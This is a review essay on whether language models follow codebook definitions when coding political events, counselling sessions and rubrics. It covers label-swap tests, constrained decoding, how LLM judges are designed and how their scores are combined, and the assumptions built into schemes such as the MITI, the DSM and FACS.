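Political event coding turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies it using PLOVER, a scheme with 15 main categories that is based on CAMEO. The coder gets a text with two parties marked as source and target, and codes what the source did to the target.

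Their example is a hunger strike by Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist, against abuses by the security forces. The code is THREATEN if he announces the strike, PROTEST if he carries it out, and YIELD if he ends it after negotiations. A model that matched the words "hunger strike" to the most familiar label would code all three as PROTEST, which is correct only for the strike itself.

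Halterman and Keith devised three tests that change the codebook and leave the text alone, and He and colleagues adapted them to event coding:

- In the order test, the researcher reverses or shuffles the entries. The rules are the same, so the codes should be too.
- In the neutral-label test, the researcher replaces each name with a placeholder such as LABEL_1 and keeps the definitions. The model should return the placeholder attached to the matching definition.
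- In the swapped-label test, the researcher keeps the definitions but reassigns the names, so that no definition keeps its own. In He and colleagues' version, the definition of protest gets the name MOBILIZE and the definition of threat gets the name AID.

The table shows the correct answers for the hunger strike. The placeholder numbers are only illustrative.

| Codebook | Strike announced | Strike carried out | Strike ended |
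|---|---|---|---|
| Original | THREATEN | PROTEST | YIELD |
| Entries reversed or shuffled | THREATEN | PROTEST | YIELD |
| Neutral labels | LABEL_10 | LABEL_11 | LABEL_6 |
| Swapped labels | AID | MOBILIZE | The new name for the "yield" definition |

Passing the order test is weak evidence that a model follows the definitions, because a model that ignored them and coded by category name could also give stable answers. The neutral-label test rules out coding by name, but a model could still use the definition of protest only to identify the everyday idea, then code by that idea even where the definition is narrower.

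The swapped-label test is the harshest, but its instructions are also the strangest. A person whose codebook labelled threats as AID would probably suspect a typing error. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that GPT-4 declined to answer on one task when given plainly wrong definitions. A model could therefore score poorly on swapped labels because it resists an absurd instruction, yet still follow sensible definitions well.

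Another of Halterman and Keith's tests comes closer to what a professional manual requires. They add a note to a category saying, for example, that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they add "And we also support elephants" to the document. They then try all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. The model should drop the label only when the codebook contains the rule and the document mentions elephants. The rule is artificial, but much of the MITI consists of exclusions like this.

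### Three political science codebooks

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith built these tests into a framework with five stages:

1. Write the codebook in a format that people and models can both read, and decide how accurate the codes need to be.
2. Run the tests that need no human codes. These include the order test and some simple checks, such as whether the model can name the category when shown its definition word for word.
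3. Code a sample by hand and measure how well the model matches it.
4. Analyse the errors, using the neutral-label, swapped-label and exclusion tests, removing parts of the codebook one at a time, and reading the model's answers.
5. If the results are still too poor, train the model on coded examples.

They tried the framework on codebooks for political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), protests in the United States (8 categories) and statements in party manifestos (142 categories). The four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three did well on the simple checks, but all four changed some of their codes when the entries were reordered. The two that went on to the later stages, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly on the exclusion test and got worse when the labels were neutral or swapped.

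The target was an F1 score above 0.7. The better model reached 0.57 on Pakistan, 0.65 on US protests and 0.19 on the manifestos. Rewriting the codebooks in the new format helped with the first two, raising Mistral's score on US protests from 0.51 to 0.65, but made no clear difference to the manifestos.

Mistral scored 0.53 with the full Pakistan codebook, 0.29 with names alone, and 0.20 with names and one-sentence definitions, so the short definitions seem, surprisingly, to have done harm. Both shortened prompts also lacked the closing reminder of how to answer, and removing only that reminder lowered the score by 0.11. The low scores may therefore partly reflect confusion about the task.

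Mistral coded a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education. It also coded a news story as a rally, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, even though the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

### Better guidance, unstable codes

He and colleagues gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1) increasing amounts of guidance. At first the models had only the names of the 15 categories. A compact codebook added short definitions, and an enriched one added worked examples and rules for borderline cases. The enriched codebook explains, for example, that promised aid is AGREE, delivered aid is AID, and peacekeepers sent to help count as AID, not MOBILIZE.

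The main measure was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The models coded 1,033 examples for this measure and a subset of 312 for the three tests. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Guidance | Macro-F1 | Codes changed by reversing the entries | F1 with neutral labels | F1 with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
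| Names only | 0.457 | | | |
| Short definitions | 0.574 | 25.5% | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched guidance | 0.633 | 21.2% | 0.519 | 0.081 |

(The last two columns weight each category by how common it is, so they aren't directly comparable with macro-F1.)

The written guidance helped, and every model did best with the enriched codebook. The guidance helped most with fine distinctions. On the simple question of whether an event was cooperation or conflict, the models scored 0.893 with the category names alone and 0.914 with the enriched codebook. This fits the idea that a manual helps most where its categories differ from what a reader would guess.

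In the order test, reversing the enriched entries changed about one code in five, but accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the reversal corrected about as many codes as it made wrong. A researcher who only wants totals may accept this, as long as the new errors don't favour one category. It would be hard to defend for a judgment about one person, whose result could depend on whether Affirm came before or after Question in the prompt. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal this sensitivity to order.

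With neutral labels, the models still did fairly well if they had definitions, but scored only 0.152 with one labelled example per category and no full definitions. So these models can use the definitions to choose a category.

The scores with swapped labels look very poor, but He and colleagues warn that the swap was incomplete. They changed the name at the head of each entry but not the general instructions or any mentions of other categories inside the definitions. For Sidhoum's hunger strike, the correct answer was now MOBILIZE, while the instructions still listed "protest to request" as PROTEST. A model that answered PROTEST might have been relying on the familiar meaning or following the instructions. Because the score doesn't distinguish between the two, it is poor evidence that the models ignored the definitions. He and colleagues also didn't give the altered codebooks to human coders,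 who might have struggled too.

### Larger models

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a swapped-label test on Halterman and Keith's three codebooks and included a model about ten times as large, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They counted how often answers matched the reassigned definition, the original label, or neither. The figures come from 200 documents per codebook and a single reassignment.

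| Codebook | Mistral 7B: new definition / original label | Llama 3.3 70B: new definition / original label |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 16.5% / 56.0% | 24.5% / 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 6.0% / 15.5% | 24.5% / 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.0% / 28.5% | 0.0% / 49.5% |

The larger model followed the new definitions more often on two of the codebooks, but it also kept to the original labels more often on all three. The main decrease was in answers that fitted neither. Mishra and colleagues' test probably has the same weakness as He and colleagues'. Mishra and colleagues moved the names but left each entry's text unchanged. In the Pakistan codebook, the definition of a riot begins "A riot is a violent clash", so that entry contradicts itself when it is given another name.

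A more natural test is to replace one plausible definition with another. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) did this with toxic comments, which some datasets define as attacks on people's identity and others as any disruptive behaviour. It tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini. Definitions borrowed from another dataset systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models reported the same confidence as before, so a developer who supplies the wrong definition can't rely on low confidence scores to reveal the mistake.

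Correct guidance also had a limited effect. When a model made an error given only the task name, adding definitions, examples or an automatically improved prompt fixed it only 34.8% of the time. In some of the remaining cases the human label may be wrong, and a prompt shouldn't make the model match it. Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain what makes content toxic. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to code that dataset more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41). A developer could ask a model what it understands by "affirmation" before choosing it to apply the MITI, but the correlation is too weak for this question to replace a test on coded sessions.

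None of these studies ran the renaming tests on a leading model of 2026, so the failure rates they found may not apply to one. The indirect evidence on stronger models is mixed. Parikh's model coders responded to his codebook, but the definitions Lenz and colleagues supplied hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and accuracy can't show whether a model used them. The order test would be an easy place to start, since it needs no human codes.

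### Errors that come from the codebook

A model that disagrees with the human codes may be following the codebook exactly. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B code the reports from Pakistan, then checked a sample of its errors against the codebook. The model had coded 30% of the reports in the category "Other" as assassinations. The codebook defines an assassination as an attempt to kill a specific individual, but a clarification adds that the label applies when "a body is found with bullet wounds". Many unexplained killings fit that wording, so the model had some basis for its codes.

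Tai and Li rewrote the clarification to require evidence that someone had singled out the victim, and replaced the vague description of "Other" with definite conditions. On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The changes also helped a second model, Gemma 4. Tai and Li did not revise another weak category, government attacks on civilians, because the human codes for it were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different codes.

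They also looked at a codebook for how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits. They report that its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who worked from the published text reached about 0.43. Evidently the training taught the original coders rules that the text left out, so it would be unfair to count every error a model makes with that text as a failure to follow definitions.

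Revising a codebook to suit one model can worsen another's performance. When Tai and Li revised the entry on sharing credit to suit Gemma, Gemma's F1 on that category rose by 0.044, but Llama's average F1 across all categories fell by 0.035. A developer who switches models therefore needs to test the codebook again. Tai and Li also caution that a higher F1 means only that a model reproduces the human codes better, not that the new wording is a better definition.

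### Putting the rules into software

A developer can ask about one code at a time so that the model has less text to keep track of. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends asking one question at a time, but Halterman and Keith found in early experiments that using one category per call did not improve accuracy and took much more computing time.

A more promising approach is to let software apply the rules, as the DSM-5-TR decision trees did for diagnosis. In a comparison by He and colleagues, a 2024 event coder that works this way had a macro-F1 score of 0.824, while the four models with enriched guidance averaged 0.633. The event coder's model only estimates whether the text implies a given sentence, such as "Sidhoum protested against the security forces", rather than choosing a code from a codebook.

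The system would handle the announced hunger strike roughly as follows. It first scores sentences for all the categories and keeps the best candidates, probably including PROTEST. It then compares past and future versions of each and finds that the text supports "will protest" better than "protested". A hand-written rule converts a future protest into THREATEN, and further rules settle any remaining close calls. The model can still be wrong about whether the strike has happened, but once it identifies the protest as a future one, the rule codes it as a threat.

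The older system's real advantage is somewhat smaller than the gap of 0.19. Gemma 2, the best of the four models, scored 0.718 with the enriched codebook, and the researchers who built the older system also built the test set, which may have helped them design the rules. We can also infer little about larger models from this comparison. Still, a system built on older technology beat newer models that were given the rules. However, somebody has to write the system's sentences and tree by hand and rewrite them whenever the scheme changes.

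Software can also reduce the effect of order. A developer could run each item with the entries in several orders, take the most common code, and have a person review any item whose code changes with the order. Similarly, He and colleagues suggest human review for cases that fail adherence checks.

### Training on coded cases

Training produced the largest gains in Halterman and Keith's study. Training on nearly 21,000 coded reports from Pakistan raised Mistral's F1 on new reports from 0.53 to 0.82. Its F1 also rose from 0.15 to 0.38 on the manifestos and from 0.65 to 0.72 on US protests, where always choosing the most common category would score 0.51. The training examples included the codebook, so the models could in principle have learned to apply it better.

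Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on each of the three datasets and repeated the swapped-label test. The training mostly taught the models to reproduce the original labels. In all six cases, the trained model kept to those labels more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It followed the reassigned definitions less often in two cases, about as often in three, and 2 points more often in one.

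That may be what a researcher wants, since the old codes may reflect rules that were never written down. But it becomes a problem when a profession revises its manual. A model trained on sessions coded with the 2010 MITI might keep applying the old boundaries wherever the 2014 manual uses the same name for a code. It also weakens oversight, because a person may check a code against a written definition that had little influence on the model's choice.

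Examples in the prompt raise the same issue. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral the 20 coded reports from Pakistan most similar to the one it was coding, along with the codebook, its F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774. Taking the most common code among those 20 reports, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain, so the answer had largely come from the examples.

Changing the examples was also the most effective way to make a model adopt a new scheme. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but left the old codes on the examples, Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02 on all three codebooks. When they recoded the examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Anyone who updates a manual in a prompt should therefore recode the examples too.

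## Fixed answer formats and item-by-item scoring

After choosing definitions, a developer still has to decide how the model should return its codes. The model could write a paragraph, fill in a form, give one overall score or judge every item. It could also handle the items together or one at a time. These choices can change the results even when the text of the codebook stays the same.

### What a schema guarantees

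A schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted answer. For the MITI, it might require a record with two fields, "reason" and "code", and allow only the manual's ten behaviour codes in the "code" field. Developers usually ask for such records in JSON, a plain-text format that most software can read.

The developer can describe the format in the prompt, which does not guarantee that the model will follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities of the possible tokens. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

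Suppose the model is coding the remark "You've cut down before, so you know you can", and each label is a single token. It gives a probability of 0.4 to Affirm, 0.3 to Simple Reflection and 0.3 to "Encouragement", which isn't a MITI code. The schema rules out Encouragement, so the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.57 and 0.43. The model is now certain to return a MITI code, but Affirm is still more likely than Simple Reflection, whether or not it is correct.

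Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that, for a given piece of reasoning, this procedure can't lower the chance of the correct answer:

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, free) / Z

Z is the share of probability that the model had placed on permitted tokens, multiplied across the steps that lead to the correct answer. It is 0.7 in the example and cannot exceed 1, so the chance of a correct answer rises or stays the same.

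The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, but a carelessly written schema may not. The MITI tells coders who can't decide between Confront and a reflection to assign no code. If the schema has no value for "no code", the model has to return a wrong code in those cases.

A good schema guarantees that software can read every complete response and that no required item is missing. It can't guarantee a correct choice, and neither could the software check that Cardozo and colleagues used. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which concerns small models, calls the worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema". Such errors are easier to overlook than broken records, which cause the software to fail.

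### The dispute over strict formats

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict formats make models reason worse. The researchers gave five models arithmetic problems and puzzles, and asked for the answers in plain text or in a format such as JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% of the arithmetic problems right in plain text, 75% when the prompt just asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Almost none of the answers were unreadable, so unreadable answers don't explain the drop.

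On classification tasks, however, JSON often did as well as plain text or better, for instance when a model had to choose among 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some errors. Coding is a kind of classification, so these results are probably more relevant to model judges.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that specialises in constrained output, and pointed out that the prompts for the two conditions were not equivalent. One JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote better prompts for Llama 3 8B and found structured output slightly more accurate on all three tasks he reran (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). His company has an interest in that result, but the prompt did have the fault he described.

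Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and some gained.

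Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt was the same. This seems to conflict with the extra loss of 1.6 points, but the two studies treated unreadable answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted them as wrong, so constrained decoding scored higher by preventing them. Lee and colleagues tried to recover an answer from broken responses, which left less for constrained decoding to improve. Nguyen and colleagues' largest gains (up to 17.4%) came from constraints that used facts about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. A list of permitted codes is the same kind of constraint.

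Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a fixed format lowers accuracy depends on how close a task is to the limit of what a model can do. On easy arithmetic, using JSON made little difference to any of four models. The table shows the accuracy of three of them on hard competition mathematics. In the middle condition, the prompt asked for the same detailed analysis as the JSON prompt but didn't require a particular format.

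| Model | Short prompt, free answer | Detailed prompt, free answer | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from long records that hit the output limit before reaching an answer, but GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted even with four times the limit. Stronger models may also lose accuracy. On still harder problems, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

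Fan's explanation, that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's spare capacity, is plausible but hard to use for prediction. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate without a format, so nobody could have predicted from those scores which would lose 36 points. A developer has to test the format on the model they plan to use.

None of these studies had a model apply a coding manual. Telling an open question from a closed one takes little reasoning, so a strict format probably reduces accuracy only slightly there, but it might matter more for a judgment such as whether a reflection adds meaning. A simple remedy is to let the model reason freely and fill in the form afterwards. In a separate run of Fan's test, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% with no form. Lee and colleagues likewise recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the models answer first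 and reformat in a second step.

### Reasons before the verdict

A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so it can weigh the evidence in writing before choosing a code only if the "reason" field comes before the "code" field. Otherwise, the written reason can only justify a choice the model has already made.

This explains part of the 2024 result. Tam and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of names, all of its JSON-mode responses put the answer before the reason. The model answered without working through the problem, so the low scores are weak evidence about JSON itself.

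Tool calls can have a similar effect. Many developers require the model to submit its codes to a piece of software, and some models then skip their reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers this way, accuracy on the hard mathematics fell from 60% to 10%. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reports a milder case with GPT-5.4-mini on problems about cause and effect. On one group of these problems, forcing the tool call cut the model's typical reasoning from about 5,000 tokens to about 800. Its F1 score on the whole set was 74.7 with the forced call and 88.6 when the prompt only asked for the call. The same test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found no detectable effect.

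Field order probably matters less for models that reason at length before they write anything visible. But a verdict doesn't always follow from the reason given before it. Han and Kim saw a judge explain why a response failed and then pass it.

### One score or many

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in scoring. A holistic judgment is a single overall verdict, such as "8 out of 10". An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, as the MITI does with Empathy and Partnership. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the reply name a specific strength?"

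Atomic items can work well even in difficult fields. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote questions about law and finance, with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for judging each answer. On 101 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of two experts about as closely as the experts' verdicts matched each other, with an average kappa of 0.61 between the model and the experts and 0.59 between the experts.

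Separate verdicts are less useful if they all reflect the same overall impression. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and leadership were too closely correlated to be independent judgments. A judge who finds a counsellor's reply warm might give it credit for affirming, reflecting and collaborating when it does only one of these. In Hardy and Kim's study, the models' lesson scores rose and fell together across dimensions, which looks like a halo effect.

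*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a scoring tool designed to prevent this by sending each criterion to the model in a separate call. The model then judges each item without access to its other verdicts. But every call still includes the whole reply, so the same favourable impression could affect every verdict.

A better test of a halo effect uses material that is good in some ways and bad in others. Rao and Callison-Burch created 100 chatbot conversations for this purpose, including some that are factually wrong but naturally written. Gemini 3 Flash agreed fairly well with the intended labels on both accuracy (kappa 0.64) and naturalness (weighted kappa 0.72), which would be difficult for a judge relying on a single general impression. But the conversations and labels were synthetic, and real conversations may be less clear-cut.

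*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared calls that contained one item with calls that contained several. The models judged research reports of about 7,000 tokens and records of AI coding sessions of about 49,000 tokens, all of which also had human verdicts. For the research reports, combining items raised or lowered accuracy only slightly. For the coding sessions, all six models tested became less accurate once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. Peng and colleagues attribute this to having to find evidence for several items when it is scattered through a long record. This is a different problem from a halo effect. The result suggests that a 20-minute counselling session might need smaller batches of items than a single reply.

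Separate calls suit checklists better than mutually exclusive codes. If a model checks for Affirm in one call and Simple Reflection in another, it may assign both codes, and someone would then have to write a rule for choosing between them. Halterman and Keith put the whole codebook into one prompt for the same reason.

### Judges that return only probabilities

A decision model is the extreme case of a fixed answer format. It returns only a probability for each permitted answer, so it cannot reason in words. It also judges a text on all the criteria in a single request.

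In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the cheaper language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran most of the tests in September 2026 and added the Decider in October. The models judged 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine human-labelled datasets, which included chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Each decision model was compared with each language model on each dataset, for a total of 27 comparisons per decision model.

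| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate than the language model | 4 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| Significantly less accurate | 4 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Cost of the language models, relative to the decision model | 16 to 325 times | 18 to 357 times |
| Language model verdicts that repeated its most confident errors | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| The same figure if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |

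Jev judged all nine sets in 29 seconds for about six cents. Eleven of Jev's comparisons were inconclusive, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that two judges are equally good. Still, the language models gained surprisingly little from being able to write out their reasons.

The last two rows of the table matter most to anyone hoping to catch errors by adding a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepts a decision model's confident verdicts and passes the rest to a language model. Even when the confidence cutoffs were chosen using the right answers, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

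These conclusions held whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. They also held with more reasoning effort and with each company's more expensive models. If halo effects from whole-rubric scoring had been a main source of error, judging each criterion separately should have helped more.

Some of the shared errors may come from different scoring rules rather than misreading. For the sets that mostly used rating scales, the judges worked from rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had written, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that unstated rating conventions could explain why most judges gave lower scores than people did. On one set of chatbot replies, always giving the same answer would have been right 60% of the time, while Jev and the three language models were right 39% to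 55% of the time.

### Two options or three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how rubric design affects models' agreement with people. Its benchmark has 101 research questions with 2,593 expert-written criteria. Nine annotators and three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether AI-written reports satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

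Agreement between models and people, measured by macro-F1, was between 0.53 and 0.57 with these three options and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating.

But they produced the two-option verdicts afterwards, by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". Merging raises agreement automatically, because any disagreement between those two labels disappears. If the three labels were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would have a macro-F1 of 0.33 before merging and 0.50 after it, a gain of 17 points with no improvement in judgment. The result therefore doesn't show that models judge better when they have only two options.

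A two-option format also doesn't settle how to label partial cases. Peng and colleagues, whose labels were all yes or no, found that models often treated fragments of evidence as fully satisfying a criterion. On the coding sessions, a stricter prompt that required the criterion to be explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

Exact agreement can make judgments on longer scales look worse than they are. On the four rating-scale criteria in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash matched the label exactly in 38% to 58% of cases but was within one step in 85% to 93%.

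### Examples and longer criteria

Sharma and colleagues also compared criteria with and without short bracketed examples, such as the name of a relevant policy. The examples raised agreement with people by 1 to 4 points.

In another condition, a language model expanded the criteria with qualifications and examples, and agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If the annotators had judged by the original wording, the models were now applying a different standard, which would be the same problem as with Han and Kim's rewritten clauses. The added length alone probably didn't cause the drop, since He and colleagues' models did best with the longest codebook.

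### Required quotations and calibration

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combined several of these ideas in a system called RULERS. It works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist. The system then locks the checklist, so that every text gets exactly the same version.
2. The judge codes each item as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the evidence against the text where it can.
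3. A statistical formula, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the checklist results to the human scale.

The last stage corrects a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. The table gives weighted kappas for agreement with human scores on student essays. CheckEval, an existing method, also uses a checklist, but Hong and colleagues ran it without calibration.

| Judge | One direct score | CheckEval | RULERS |
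|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The gains are large, but RULERS was calibrated on 200 human scores, while the other methods were not calibrated. CheckEval's results suggest that a checklist alone often adds little, so calibration may account for much of the difference. Hong and colleagues calibrated the other methods too in further tests, and report that calibration does not account for all of the difference. The improvement was also uneven, as RULERS was not the best method for rating summaries with either Llama model.

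Requiring quotations prevents the judge from basing a code on something the text doesn't contain, but it doesn't ensure that the quoted words justify the code. For example, "You did great!" might be an accurate quotation from a session, but under the MITI it is too general to count as an Affirm. Quotations also help little with a code of 0, since no single passage can prove that something is absent.

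### Adding the items up

Someone who wants a single score has to choose a rule for combining the items. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults, and calculate:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

The verdict is 1 if the text meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking even if every verdict is correct. Here is an invented rubric for two replies to a client who wants to drink less:

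| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the client's own reason for changing | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a specific strength | 2 | Yes | No |
| Asks an open question | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives advice without permission | −5 | Yes | No |
| **Items in the reply's favour** | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **Weighted score** | | 4/9 = 0.44 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

Reply A scores higher on a simple count, and Reply B scores higher when the codes are weighted. If the penalty for unrequested advice were 3 instead of 5, Reply A would score higher on both. Raters could agree on every code and still disagree about how serious the advice was.

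Missing verdicts cause the same difficulty. *Autorubric* allows a judge to answer "cannot assess", and the user decides whether to skip such items or count them as zero, among other options. Suppose one session meets three of six criteria, fails one and has two that the judge cannot assess, while another meets four and fails two. The second session scores 0.67 either way, but the first scores higher (0.75) if the user skips the missing items and lower (0.50) if they count as zero.

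A floor on the score can also change how chatbots rank. *Autorubric* raises any negative total to 0, so a chatbot that scores 0.6 on one reply and −0.6 on another averages 0.3 instead of 0 and beats one that scores 0.2 on both. A floor also hides how bad the worst replies are, which is often what a safety reviewer most wants to know. Akyürek and colleagues had a related problem when comparing models on separate categories of criteria. For certain questions, some categories contained only faults, and the usual scoring couldn't distinguish between the models there, so they rescaled the scores using the lowest and highest possible totals.

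The MITI avoids some of these choices by keeping its global scores separate from its behaviour counts instead of adding all its codes into one total. A counsellor can therefore score well on Empathy and still be recorded as giving unrequested advice. A developer who combines these scores and counts into a single number has to invent the weights, which the published reliability figures for the MITI's codes don't cover.

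## The contested assumptions inside professional schemes

Choosing the weights for a total score is a value judgment. A professional manual contains many more, which its authors made long before anyone pasted it into a prompt. Critics of fixed schemes build an argument on this:

1. A scheme's categories carry a theory about what matters.
2. A fixed scheme applies that theory to every case, including cases it fits badly.
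3. A model applies it to far more cases than people could, and without a trained coder's discretion.
4. Disputed choices therefore come to look like measurements.

Bowker and Star (1999) write in *Sorting Things Out* that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They think people can't stop classifying, but they worry that people stop noticing the choices behind the categories. The premises hold to different degrees for different schemes, and some schemes make their choices much easier to see than others.

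### How much theory a scheme carries

The MITI is explicitly based on motivational interviewing, which assumes that people change more readily when they voice their own reasons. The manual therefore treats Seeking Collaboration and Emphasizing Autonomy as good practice, and Persuade and Confront as departures from it. If a doctor tells a patient who drinks, "Your liver tests are worse than last year. You really have to stop," the first sentence is coded as Giving Information and the second as Persuade. A doctor from another tradition might think the second sentence was the most useful part of the consultation. A MITI coder doesn't have to decide whether that is right, because the instrument measures whether a session was good motivational interviewing, and a low score doesn't by itself show that the care was bad.

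That mistake is easier to make when researchers use the scheme in another culture. Where people expect firm advice from a professional, a client might find repeated requests for permission evasive, or might find them a welcome change. Agreement between coders can't show which. Cardozo and colleagues' two facilitators agreed closely on some codes in Spanish-language sessions from Colombia, which shows that people can apply those codes there, but not that the counselling suits Colombian teenagers. Their scheme also left out seeking collaboration and emphasising autonomy, the codes that depend most on a view of how counsellor and client should relate. To test the theory in a new setting, researchers would need to find out whether clients there change more when counsellors do more of what the MITI scores highly.

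When the third edition of the DSM (DSM-III) appeared in 1980, psychiatrists disagreed about what causes mental illness. Its editors tried to keep theory out by taking no position on causes and defining disorders by their symptoms, as Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) recounts.

But a scheme that is neutral about causes still needs rules about what counts as a disorder. To diagnose major depression, a clinician must find at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one. Someone with four symptoms doesn't qualify, however badly they suffer. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, said the threshold was five because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

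The DSM also listed homosexuality as a disorder until the 1970s, and Bowker and Star note that its removal followed vigorous lobbying by gay and lesbian advocates. Two psychiatrists could easily have agreed about which patients were gay, so better agreement between clinicians would not have exposed the problem. A model judge working from the 1968 edition would have coded those patients as disordered and could have supported each code with an accurate quotation.

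### From a scowl to anger

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) depends on much less theory. Its coders watch a video and record visible movements, called action units. For example, raising the inner corners of the eyebrows is action unit 1, and lowering them is action unit 4. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls the system "purely descriptive" because coders record movements without judging whether they express an emotion. Experts train for many weeks and approach a reliability of 0.80 on individual units.

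The dispute concerns the next step, inferring emotion from facial movement. Many companies and training courses treat a scowl as a sign of anger and a smile as one of happiness. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on six emotions, covering adults in several cultures, children, and people blind from birth. People scowl when angry more often than chance, but many angry people don't scowl, and people often scowl when they aren't angry, so nobody can diagnose an emotion from the movement alone.

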